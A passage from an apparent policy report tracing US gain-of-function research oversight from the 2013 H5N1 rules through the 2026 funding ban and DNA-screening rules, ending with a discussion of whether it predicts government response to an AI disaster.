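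HHS adopted a stricter policy for H5N1 in February 2013, about 15 months after the controversy began. Proposals to make the virus spread through the air between mammals had to meet seven criteria and pass a review above the level of the funding agency. Epstein considers the most important criterion to be that the virus could also evolve naturally, because studying a pathogen that would never arise outside a laboratory risks causing a pandemic without helping to prevent one. That August, HHS extended the policy to H7N9, another bird flu, which had killed people in China.

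These measures did not satisfy the critics. In December 2013, 56 scientists asked the European Commission for a risk-benefit analysis, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Fouchier and others objected that restrictions on publishing interfered with academic freedom.

### The 2014 accidents and the funding pause

In June 2014, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta may have been exposed to live anthrax that their colleagues thought they had killed. In July, officials revealed that someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cardboard box on the NIH campus in Maryland. The same month, it emerged that the CDC had sent flu samples contaminated with H5N1 to another laboratory.

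These incidents gave critics evidence that even the country's most respected laboratories made serious mistakes, though none involved gain-of-function research. That summer a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group demanded that researchers curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly assessed the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and could be done safely.

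On October 17, four months after the anthrax incident, the White House gave the critics much of what they wanted. It paused new federal funding for projects that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The government planned to finish its review and adopt a new policy in less than a year (U.S. Government, 2014).

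The pause was unusual. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) notes that since 2001 the government had responded to fears about the misuse of biology with guidance, not moratoriums. But the pause affected few scientists. The NIH institute that funds most of this research had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year, and it sent letters covering 18 grants and contracts at 14 institutions.

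Sources disagree about how many projects the pause stopped. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says that it stopped 18, of which 7 later received exemptions. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that it stopped 21, of which 10 later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. On either count, 11 projects remained paused.

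Some of the exemptions corrected an obvious problem. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported that the pause had interrupted efforts to develop a small-animal model for MERS, a dangerous disease that had recently emerged in the Middle East. Kawaoka objected more broadly, telling NPR (2014) that flu researchers had already been through one moratorium and a round of new rules, and that nothing would satisfy critics who wanted "zero risk."

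NIH decided that the pause did not apply to a grant that supported work on modified bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, though critics later thought it should have applied. NIH did require the researchers to stop and report back if a modified virus grew much better than the original.

### The dispute over benefits and risks

Supporters of the research argue that dangerous new viruses will evolve whether or not scientists study them. If experiments show which mutations help bird flu spread among mammals, health officials can watch for those mutations in wild strains and start work on a vaccine sooner. Samuel Stanley, who chaired NSABB, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist." Supporters acknowledge that safer methods can suggest a virus might become more transmissible, but say only a gain-of-function experiment can prove it. They also think the benefits of basic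 research are so hard to predict that a formal analysis is likely to miss many of them.

Critics such as Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, accept that an accident is unlikely to start a pandemic, but argue that the harm would be so large that even a small chance matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of work at one laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, which very few research projects could justify. If the chance is instead 1 in 100 million, the expected harm is one death every ten years.

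Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, partly because no single database collects reports of laboratory accidents. When Lipsitch presented his risk calculations at a workshop, Fouchier answered, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense."

The benefits are just as uncertain. If natural pandemics killed 10 million people every 50 years, they would kill an average of 200,000 a year. A laboratory whose discoveries reduced that by 0.5% would save 1,000 lives a year, enough to offset even the higher estimate of risk. Lipsitch doubts the experiments help nearly this much. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, he says that every natural strain is different, so learning how one might evolve is not very useful.

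Another objection is ethical. These experiments can put people thousands of miles from the laboratory at risk, and unlike volunteers in a drug trial, those people have not agreed to it. Lipsitch and two colleagues argued in 2015 that the principles for research on human subjects should therefore apply to these experiments, including the requirement that no other method could produce the same benefit.

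Experts were still divided a decade later. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, four said the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments and four disagreed. GAO found no outbreak that had definitively resulted from the research, although some of its sources thought COVID-19 might have. The absence of such an outbreak would not rule out even the higher risk in the example, because at that risk 11 laboratories working for ten years would have only about a 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic.

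### The P3CO framework

The review took more than three years, though it was supposed to take less than one. NIH commissioned a risk-benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which delivered about 1,000 pages in April 2016. The National Academies held two public meetings, and the philosopher Michael Selgelid wrote an ethical analysis for NIH, *Gain-of-Function Research*. In May 2016 NSABB recommended extra review for a small class of experiments but did not recommend a permanent ban.

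The White House turned this advice into guidance on January 9, 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office. The Trump administration kept it. On December 19, 2017, HHS adopted its own version, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), and lifted the pause for the research it funds. No other department set up an equivalent review, so the pause technically continued at other departments, but HHS was the only one known to fund such work.

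P3CO applied to research reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. Epstein regards this as a major improvement on earlier policies because it depended on what an experiment might produce rather than on a list of viruses. Reviewers had to consider eight criteria, including whether the risks were justified and whether a safer method could answer the same question. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) directed them to recommend against any project that did not meet all eight.

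The framework had several gaps, however. It automatically exempted surveillance and vaccine development, whereas NSABB had said only that such work would not usually need extra review. It did not cover privately funded research, which one later estimate put at a quarter of US research on human pathogens. And the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether it was dangerous enough to send to the HHS reviewers.

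Agencies seldom sent projects to the P3CO reviewers. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists two projects in 2018, one in 2019 and one in 2024. The first two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had stopped, and HHS approved them with changes. HHS rejected the parts of the other two that involved enhanced pathogens, so the reviewers were evidently willing to turn work down.

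Epstein reports that people who helped write the P3CO policy were surprised by how few projects went to review. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 probably worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. But if even a third of them were right, P3CO missed most of the research it was meant to cover.

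Lipsitch called P3CO "a small step forward" but thought the rule about safer methods would be easy to satisfy. A researcher who asks whether a particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets can find out for certain only by doing the dangerous experiment. Evans (2018) similarly criticized the rule, in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, for overlooking different experiments that could serve the same purpose. Collins did not consider the new policy "a particularly significant change."

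### Why the pause came quickly and the rules stayed narrow

| Event | Deaths | Response | Time from event | Legal form | Status at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | Controls on who may hold listed pathogens | 9 months | Statute | In force |
| Mousepox experiment, 2001 | 0 | Fink report and NSABB | About 3 years | Advisory board | Active, but could not issue rules |
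| H5N1 experiments, 2011 | 0 | Researchers' moratorium | About 2 months | Voluntary | Ended after a year |
| H5N1 experiments, 2011 | 0 | Review of dual-use research | About 4 months | Federal funding policy | In force |
| H5N1 experiments, 2011 | 0 | HHS review of H5N1 proposals | About 15 months | Department funding policy | Replaced by P3CO |
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | 0 | Funding pause | 4 months | Federal funding policy | Lifted at HHS after 38 months |
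| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | 0 | P3CO framework | 42 months | Department funding policy | In force, with three projects reviewed |

The table simplifies the causes. The anthrax letters also contributed to the creation of NSABB, for example, and P3CO drew heavily on the 2013 policy for H5N1.

The 2014 pause came quickly partly because it was easy to impose. It needed no vote in Congress, it affected about 20 projects, and the scientists who objected depended on government funding. Railroads, by contrast, could lobby senators for two years after the East Palestine derailment. Critics of gain-of-function research had also been making their case since 2011, so they had a specific demand ready when the accidents happened.

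The government had announced from the start that the pause would last only until it adopted a new policy, and the Cambridge Working Group had not asked for a permanent ban, so fading attention does not explain why the pause ended. It better explains why the new policy was so narrow. Few people outside the field took part in the three-year review, while researchers whose grants depended on it had a strong reason to stay involved. But many of the experts who advised the government sincerely believed that a broad rule would block useful work on vaccines, and they might have recommended a narrow one even if the public had been paying attention.

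P3CO also shows that a rule can last without doing much. It was still in force in March 2025, more than seven years and two changes of president after HHS adopted it. By then it had kept enhanced-pathogen work in only two projects from receiving federal money.

The anthrax letters were the only event in the table that killed anyone, and they led to the only statute. The deaths may explain the statute, but so may the fact that the letters were a terrorist attack within weeks of September 11. Congress was far more willing to regulate people who might steal a pathogen than scientists who might accidentally release one.

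## Gain-of-function oversight since COVID-19

P3CO was two years old when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, where a virology institute had used American money to modify bat coronaviruses. Nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, but the possibility of a laboratory accident turned a dispute among specialists into a major political issue. Even so, the federal government took more than four years to write stricter rules for gain-of-function research, and six and a half to prohibit funding for the experiments it considered most dangerous.

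### The first four years

The government punished particular organizations before it changed any general rule. NIH had supported the Wuhan work through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. It ended the grant in April 2020 and later restored it with conditions. In 2023 HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth Alliance for five. Other laboratories could still propose the same kind of experiment.

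In January 2020 federal officials asked NSABB, the biosecurity advisory board, to review parts of P3CO, but the response to COVID-19 took priority and delayed the review. Officials gave the board a broader assignment in February 2022, and it approved its recommendations in January 2023. The board recommended that reviewers consider moderately dangerous pathogens as well as the worst ones, and that P3CO's automatic exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work end.

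Congress had passed a statute a month earlier, as part of a large spending law. It required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to review and update federal policy on enhanced pathogens. It also barred HHS from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens at foreign laboratories in countries of concern. This is the only federal statute since COVID-19 that deals directly with such research, and it left nearly all the details to the executive branch.

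OSTP released its new policy on May 6, 2024, creating two levels of review. The scientists' institution and the funding agency would review research that others could misuse, covering a much longer list of pathogens than the 15 on the 2012 list. Research that might produce a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen also needed review by the agency's parent department. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the rules to the pandemic and to concern about the American-funded studies in Wuhan, but noted that they were narrower than a 2023 proposal.

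Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had called P3CO a small step forward, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the risky projects it reviewed (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

### The 2025 order and the suspensions

Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which NIH planned to apply from May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

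The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended the rest until the new policy was ready. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice issued on June 18, carried out the order by terminating some foreign projects and suspending other work. By July, NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis.

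Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Other experts thought its wording was so vague and broad that it could stop fairly safe studies with large potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

OSTP finished the new policy more than ten months after its September 2, 2025 deadline. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding by November 2025, but in July 2026 the White House was still saying that a working group would explore this. Dangerous research remained restricted during these delays because the suspension stayed in place. The delays mainly hurt scientists whose projects the government had stopped on suspicion and had no procedure for clearing.

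OSTP approved the policy on July 20, 2026, and the administration released it on July 28. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, described it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The next day, Anthony Fauci, who had led NIH's infectious disease institute until 2022, declined to answer dozens of questions at a contentious Republican-led Senate hearing about his handling of the pandemic (AP (2026), *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing*). At least some senators were still interested in the pandemic more than six years after the outbreak.

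### What the 2026 policy prohibits

A project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
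4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that has been eradicated or is extinct

The other condition is that the research could cause "significant negative societal consequences," such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a large loss of farm trade. The policy's text, published by ASPR, also places mirror organisms under the first outcome. These hypothetical microbes would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognize them.

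The seven outcomes on the list are nearly the same as those in the government's 2012 policy on dual-use research. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, traces most of them to the Fink report of 2004 (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The list is a strong example of Kingdon's view that officials draw on existing proposals.

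But in 2012 the seven outcomes triggered a review, and only for work on the listed pathogens and toxins. In the 2026 policy they help define a ban that covers any microorganism or infectious material capable of harming people, animals, plants or the environment. Scientists routinely change which cells a virus can infect, for example to study it in mice, so the second condition has to separate ordinary experiments from dangerous ones.

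The policy sorts research into four categories.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| DGOF: seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF: could potentially lead to a listed outcome, and could seriously harm society | Allowed if an independent board finds that it is not DGOF |
| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
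| Other foreign research that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

The ban on work with countries of concern applies regardless of how dangerous the research is. Taken literally, it would stop federal funding for a harmless study of rice genetics in such a country.

The White House's high-risk life sciences policy allows purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent. OSTP will convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology, but the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

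### Review and penalties

Scientists must decide whether their proposal might be DGOF and confirm the answer in writing. If it might be, a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps them assess the risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the project then sends a full assessment to one independent government-wide board. The board should give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent work in a declared emergency or on a critical matter of national security.

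Hardly any projects reached the P3CO reviewers. Each year, the new board can randomly audit up to 25 percent of the proposals that scientists have declared safe, to look for projects that should have been reviewed. That is an improvement, although a scientist who wrongly declared a project safe would still have at least a 75 percent chance of avoiding the audit. The board must also report its recommendations to the public every year, which may address part of Lipsitch's complaint about secrecy.

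Scientists who discover that their work may have become DGOF must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they break the rules, they or their institution can lose current federal funding and be barred from life sciences grants for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that institutions could be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from fraud. University lawyers will probably be more cautious than virologists, because a large research university might lose hundreds of millions of dollars over one laboratory's mistake.

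The penalties depend on federal money. Universities that receive it must report any DGOF they do with other funding, but the policy does not forbid that work. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. In a footnote on the policy's first page, the White House acknowledged that stopping all such research in the United States requires "additional statutory action."

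### The missing guidance

NIH cannot process suspended projects until it publishes its own instructions and the government sets up the review board. The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, until January 16, 2027, but a later section requires guidance for research institutions within 120 days, by November 17, 2026. NIH adopted the earlier date in its July notice.

NIH appears to have missed it. On November 24, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still classed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to watch for guidance. No guidance seems to have appeared by early December. The projects NIH flagged in 2025 therefore remain paused, some for almost a year and a half.

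A delay of a few weeks is minor for this subject. But universities are supposed to have their committees and annual training in place by mid-January, and they still lack the detailed instructions those committees would apply.

### Too broad or too weak

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy covers too much. It warned that shutting down the broadly defined categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats." Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports similar worries among infectious disease and biosafety experts.

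ASPR replies that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. A footnote also allows officials to weigh the benefits for drugs and vaccines against the possible harm. These assurances have some value, but the 2014 pause interrupted work on an animal model for MERS even though officials had not intended it to. The suspension of tuberculosis studies in 2025 gives microbiologists a more recent reason to worry about how officials will interpret a broad definition.

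Other critics think the policy permits too much. Jon Fleetwood, who writes a personal newsletter, points out that the policy uses the same seven outcomes to define both the research the government may not fund and the "potential" research it may fund (Fleetwood, in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*). An agency could keep funding a dangerous project by classifying it as "potential" research. He also objects to the exception for computer design.

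Wain-Hobson defends the second category, arguing that no list can anticipate every experiment and somebody has to judge the doubtful ones. The policy also requires the board to establish that a project is not DGOF, and scientists to change their experiments so that it does not become DGOF. Fleetwood is right that the outcomes are the same, but the categories differ in how likely an outcome has to be.

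The policy leaves that difference vague. An outcome that experts consider highly unlikely does not count. One with a "non-trivial likelihood" makes a project potential DGOF, and a "substantial risk" makes it DGOF, but the policy never defines "substantial." If an experiment had a 5 percent chance of making bird flu spread more easily among mammals, one board might call that non-trivial and approve the project with changes, while another might call it substantial and reject it.

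Each objection could therefore turn out to be right under a different board. Lipsitch told Science that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive," as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. He has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, so his doubts are harder to dismiss as self-interest than those of scientists whose grants are at stake.

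### The bill in Congress and the ban in Florida

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the Risky Research Review Act in July 2024. It would require agencies to get approval from a new independent board before funding high-risk life sciences research. The Senate Homeland Security Committee approved the bill 8 to 1 that September, but it expired when that Congress ended. Paul reintroduced it in 2025, and the committee approved it 11 to 2.

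The full Senate has apparently not voted on the bill since, and it will expire again if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027. Like the rail safety bill, it has had support from both parties but could not get past the next stage. Its board would be much harder to abolish than the one in the July policy, and agencies could not overrule the board. But the bill covers only federal funding, so it would not provide the statute the White House says is needed to stop private research.

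In May 2023 Florida went further than Congress has by banning all research in the state that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funds it. Florida probably had little such research to stop, and a ban is easier to pass where no important laboratory would have to close. Legislators in Wisconsin, where Kawaoka works, proposed a ban the same year but did not pass it.

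### Other countries and the Pandemic Agreement

No other major research country appears to have adopted a ban like the American one. China passed a biosecurity law in October 2020 that requires researchers to register riskier biotechnology work or get approval for it. The pandemic may have sped up its passage, but Chinese legislators had begun considering a draft in October 2019, before the outbreak. Outsiders have little information about how strictly officials enforce the law. In 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a voluntary framework for the responsible use of the life sciences.

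WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, whereas governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions five months after that accident. The agreement deals mainly with preparing for outbreaks and sharing vaccines and other products. It includes a provision for governments to manage the risk of laboratory accidents, but it does not restrict gain-of-function research.

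Governments postponed the hardest question in the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, which was what countries should get in return for sharing samples of a dangerous virus. They left it to an annex, and no country could sign the agreement until governments had adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

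In 2024 governments agreed a less well-known reform, amending the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting outbreaks, to add a formal "pandemic emergency" alert. The changes came into force in September 2025, although the United States rejected them. Amending old rules was quicker than writing new ones, as with many domestic reforms.

### Money for the next pandemic

DeLeo and colleagues expected Congress to reform public health after the crisis receded. Congress passed some reforms in the December 2022 law, but it repeatedly declined to spend much on preparing for another pandemic.

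In March 2021 President Biden proposed $30 billion over four years for preparedness. Congress cut the amount sharply while negotiating a larger domestic spending bill, and the much smaller version that became law in August 2022 included no preparedness money. Congress also did not provide the $88 billion over five years that Biden requested in his 2022 budget. That larger request was about 2 percent of the roughly $4.6 trillion Congress had spent on responding to COVID-19. Birkland found the same preference for relief in laws on floods and hurricanes, though on a far smaller scale.

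The 2022 law created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, which opened in 2023. By spring 2025 it had almost no staff. The office still exists in law, but Congress cannot easily force a president to use it.

NIH has been more active on laboratory safety. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to extend rules written for genetically modified material to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. The agency had not adopted the proposal by late November.

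### Rules for ordering DNA

Scientists can order pieces of DNA from a company or make them with a machine on a laboratory bench. Someone could use the pieces to build a virus without ever obtaining a sample, so governments want suppliers to check what customers order and who they are. The United States adopted a framework for these checks in 2024, and Trump's 2025 order required a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

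NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy will require anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify the customer and report flagged orders. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorized, apart from limited offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test whether suppliers can catch dangerous orders.

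Eight days later, NIH published instructions requiring its researchers to use certified suppliers for DNA from July 13, 2027, and for machines from October 11. This contrasts sharply with the gain-of-function guidance, but it is much easier to tell scientists which suppliers to use than which experiments are too dangerous.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes, in Chinese, several gaps that critics quoted by Science found in the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worries that a terrorist could order short fragments from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules do not cover machines already in use and that there are other ways to modify a pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the change real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part in time.

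The rules also apply only to federally funded buyers. Two bipartisan bills would cover all suppliers, and California has considered its own law. Some companies want such a law. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, argues that firms that screen orders now lose business to those that don't (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Unlike the railroads, which supported stronger tank cars while other companies paid for most of them, responsible DNA suppliers already pay for screening and want their competitors to pay for it too.

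Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories. The 2024 framework grew out of an executive order on AI, and fear that AI could help people make pathogens has been a large part of the case for screening, so COVID-19 should not get most of the credit.

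### How durable the changes are

The table dates each measure from December 31, 2019, when Chinese officials reported the first cluster of cases.

| Measure | Adopted | Months after first report | Legal form | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to update policy on enhanced pathogens, with limits on foreign funding | December 2022 | 36 | Federal statute | In force |
| Florida's ban | May 2023 | 40 | State statute | In force |
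| Two-level review of risky research | May 2024 | 52 | Executive policy | Replaced |
| Suspension of DGOF funding | May 2025 | 64 | Executive order | In force |
| Pandemic Agreement | May 2025 | 65 | Treaty | Needs 60 ratifications to take effect |
| Ban on DGOF funding | July 2026 | 79 | Executive policy | Adopted; NIH guidance overdue |
| DNA screening | November 2026 | 82 | Executive policy | Takes full effect in October 2027 |

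The funding ban took slightly longer than the first Seveso directive, which came 71 months after the accident. But the directive was binding law, while the ban is a condition on federal grants and does not forbid privately funded research.

The ban scores poorly on legal form, but somewhat better than an ordinary executive policy. The 2022 statute requires the government to have some policy on enhanced pathogens, so a future president could weaken the ban but could not lawfully abolish it without a replacement. It is too early to apply the five-year check. Enforcement has partly begun, since NIH has stopped paying for projects, but the review board and the new penalties have no record yet.

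The restrictions have so far survived one change of government. Biden's administration replaced P3CO with a tighter policy in 2024, and Trump's replaced that with a stricter one. This suggests that the restrictions are more durable than the 2024 policy's short life implies, but it does not show what an administration that agreed with the microbiologists would do.

Such an administration would meet less resistance than one that tried to undo the tank car rule, because no company has bought equipment whose value depends on the ban, and universities would save money by closing their review committees. The DNA rules may last longer, because certified suppliers will have paid for screening and will not want to compete with firms that skip it. OSTP must review the gain-of-function policy by July 2030, but a president who takes office in January 2029 could change it before then.

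## Whether the gain-of-function case predicts the response to an AI disaster

In October 2022, two months before Congress passed its statute on enhanced pathogens, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the response to COVID-19 showed how governments would handle an AI disaster. In early 2021 he had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to work on pandemic policy as practice for AI, but by late 2022 he thought the practice had gone badly. The argument in his post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), has four premises.

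1. COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, was a clear warning about dangerous pathogen research.
2. Restricting that research would have been cheap, because governments often pay for it and few people gain from it.
3. Governments still did almost nothing.
4. Restricting AI is much harder, because far more money favors rushing ahead and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

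Soares concluded that a warning shot from AI probably would not bring adequate regulation. He reasoned that governments that couldn't adequately regulate gain-of-function research wouldn't manage it for AI, which he thought was much harder to regulate.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had already made the point more briefly. Some people hoped that AI companies could persuade governments to act by demonstrating alarming capabilities. Wentworth replied that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, despite plenty of frightening results and plenty of ideas for regulating it. He asked why AI demonstrations would work better. He also thought AI was the harder case, because everyone knows what a plague is, while the worst problems with AI may be difficult to notice.

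Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in 2025. They added on If Anyone Builds It that biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory leaks for years before COVID-19, and suggested that the world might now be in a worse position to address the risk because the issue had become political.

### Whether COVID-19 was a clear warning

COVID-19 was a warning about pandemics, but whether it was also a warning about laboratories depends largely on where people thought the virus came from. Fabian Schimpf raised this objection in the comments on Soares's post. Officials who believed the virus had jumped from an animal had no particular reason to restrict gain-of-function research, so their inaction was consistent with their beliefs. Another commenter, Roko, predicted significant action if someone found strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin.

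Nobody has found such evidence, and official bodies still disagree. The latest known joint assessment by US intelligence agencies is a January 2025 memo. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the memo through a lawsuit in June 2026 and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Hart quotes a less redacted copy, released that November, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favors the laboratory theory. The table combines the views of the agencies, the White House and an expert group that advises the WHO.

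| Body | Origin it considers more likely | Confidence or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate confidence |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low confidence |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low confidence |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Contact with an infected animal | Consider both origins plausible |
| WHO advisory group | Animal, either a bat or another species | Lacks data it requested from China |
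| White House | Laboratory leak | Calls this the true origin |

The CIA changed its view after a review requested by the Biden administration, not because of new intelligence, according to Fortune (2025). Trump's new CIA director released the result two days after being sworn in. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, said in 2023 that the agencies disagreed mainly because they weighed intelligence reports and scientific papers differently and made different judgments about what was missing.

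Much of the missing evidence is in China. WHO (2025) asked for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. China has shared none of this with WHO. Twenty-three of the advisory group's original members wrote in *COVID's origins*, a February 2026 article in Nature, that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

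Even proof of a leak would not show that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* points out that a laboratory can leak a natural virus its staff collected from bats, and that almost all the US agencies judged in 2023 that nobody had genetically engineered the virus. That judgment does not rule out gain-of-function research, because researchers can change a virus without engineering it, for example by growing it repeatedly in animals. Still, the research Soares wanted to restrict was only one of several possible causes.

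The 2014 laboratory accidents suggest that governments act faster when the cause of a disaster is clear. Nobody disputed what had gone wrong, and the White House paused funding within four months even though nobody had fallen ill. After COVID-19, which killed millions but whose origin is disputed, the government took more than five years to suspend funding again.

The government was partly to blame for the uncertainty about the pandemic's origin. In October 2023 the National Intelligence Council listed the main gaps in its knowledge. For the first two, the memo that Hart quotes reads "No specific action planned." By January 2025 the agencies intended to set up a panel of outside experts, but U.S. Right to Know could not tell whether they had. The United States has a permanent body that investigates plane crashes and derailments, but nothing similar for pandemics.

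But the dispute over the origin can't explain everything. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied to Schimpf that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which protects against both natural and laboratory viruses. Congress's repeated refusals to fund pandemic preparedness support his point. The response to COVID-19 also delayed the biosecurity board's review of the rules. And the funding ban of July 2026 came while the agencies were still divided, so the people in charge evidently acted on their belief that a laboratory was responsible, without needing proof.

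### How the origin became a partisan question

When the theory that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory first circulated in early 2020, expert institutions and many news outlets dismissed it as a conspiracy theory, and fact-checkers labeled it misinformation. By the spring of 2021 it was respectable enough for a White House investigation. The New Atlantis argues that by 2025, people's opinions on the virus's origin followed party lines and signaled which party they supported, although it gives no polling figures.

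The government's public position now depends heavily on who is in power. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID. In June 2026, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* treated a leak as established and accused Fauci of working with intelligence officials to hide it. The same week, ODNI released a memo showing that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favored an animal origin.

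The argument has continued since the ban. On November 18, 2026, Jay Bhattacharya, who runs NIH, asked a scientific journal to investigate whether Fauci and other officials had secretly helped write an influential 2020 paper that rejected a laboratory origin. One of the paper's authors replied that only the listed authors had written it. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) calls the accusation part of a long campaign against Fauci.

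The division only partly follows party lines. The CIA review that eventually favored a laboratory accident began under a Democratic president. In August 2026 the progressive site Common Dreams published *Open the Files*, an op-ed that favors a laboratory origin and calls for an independent inquiry with access to American as well as Chinese records.

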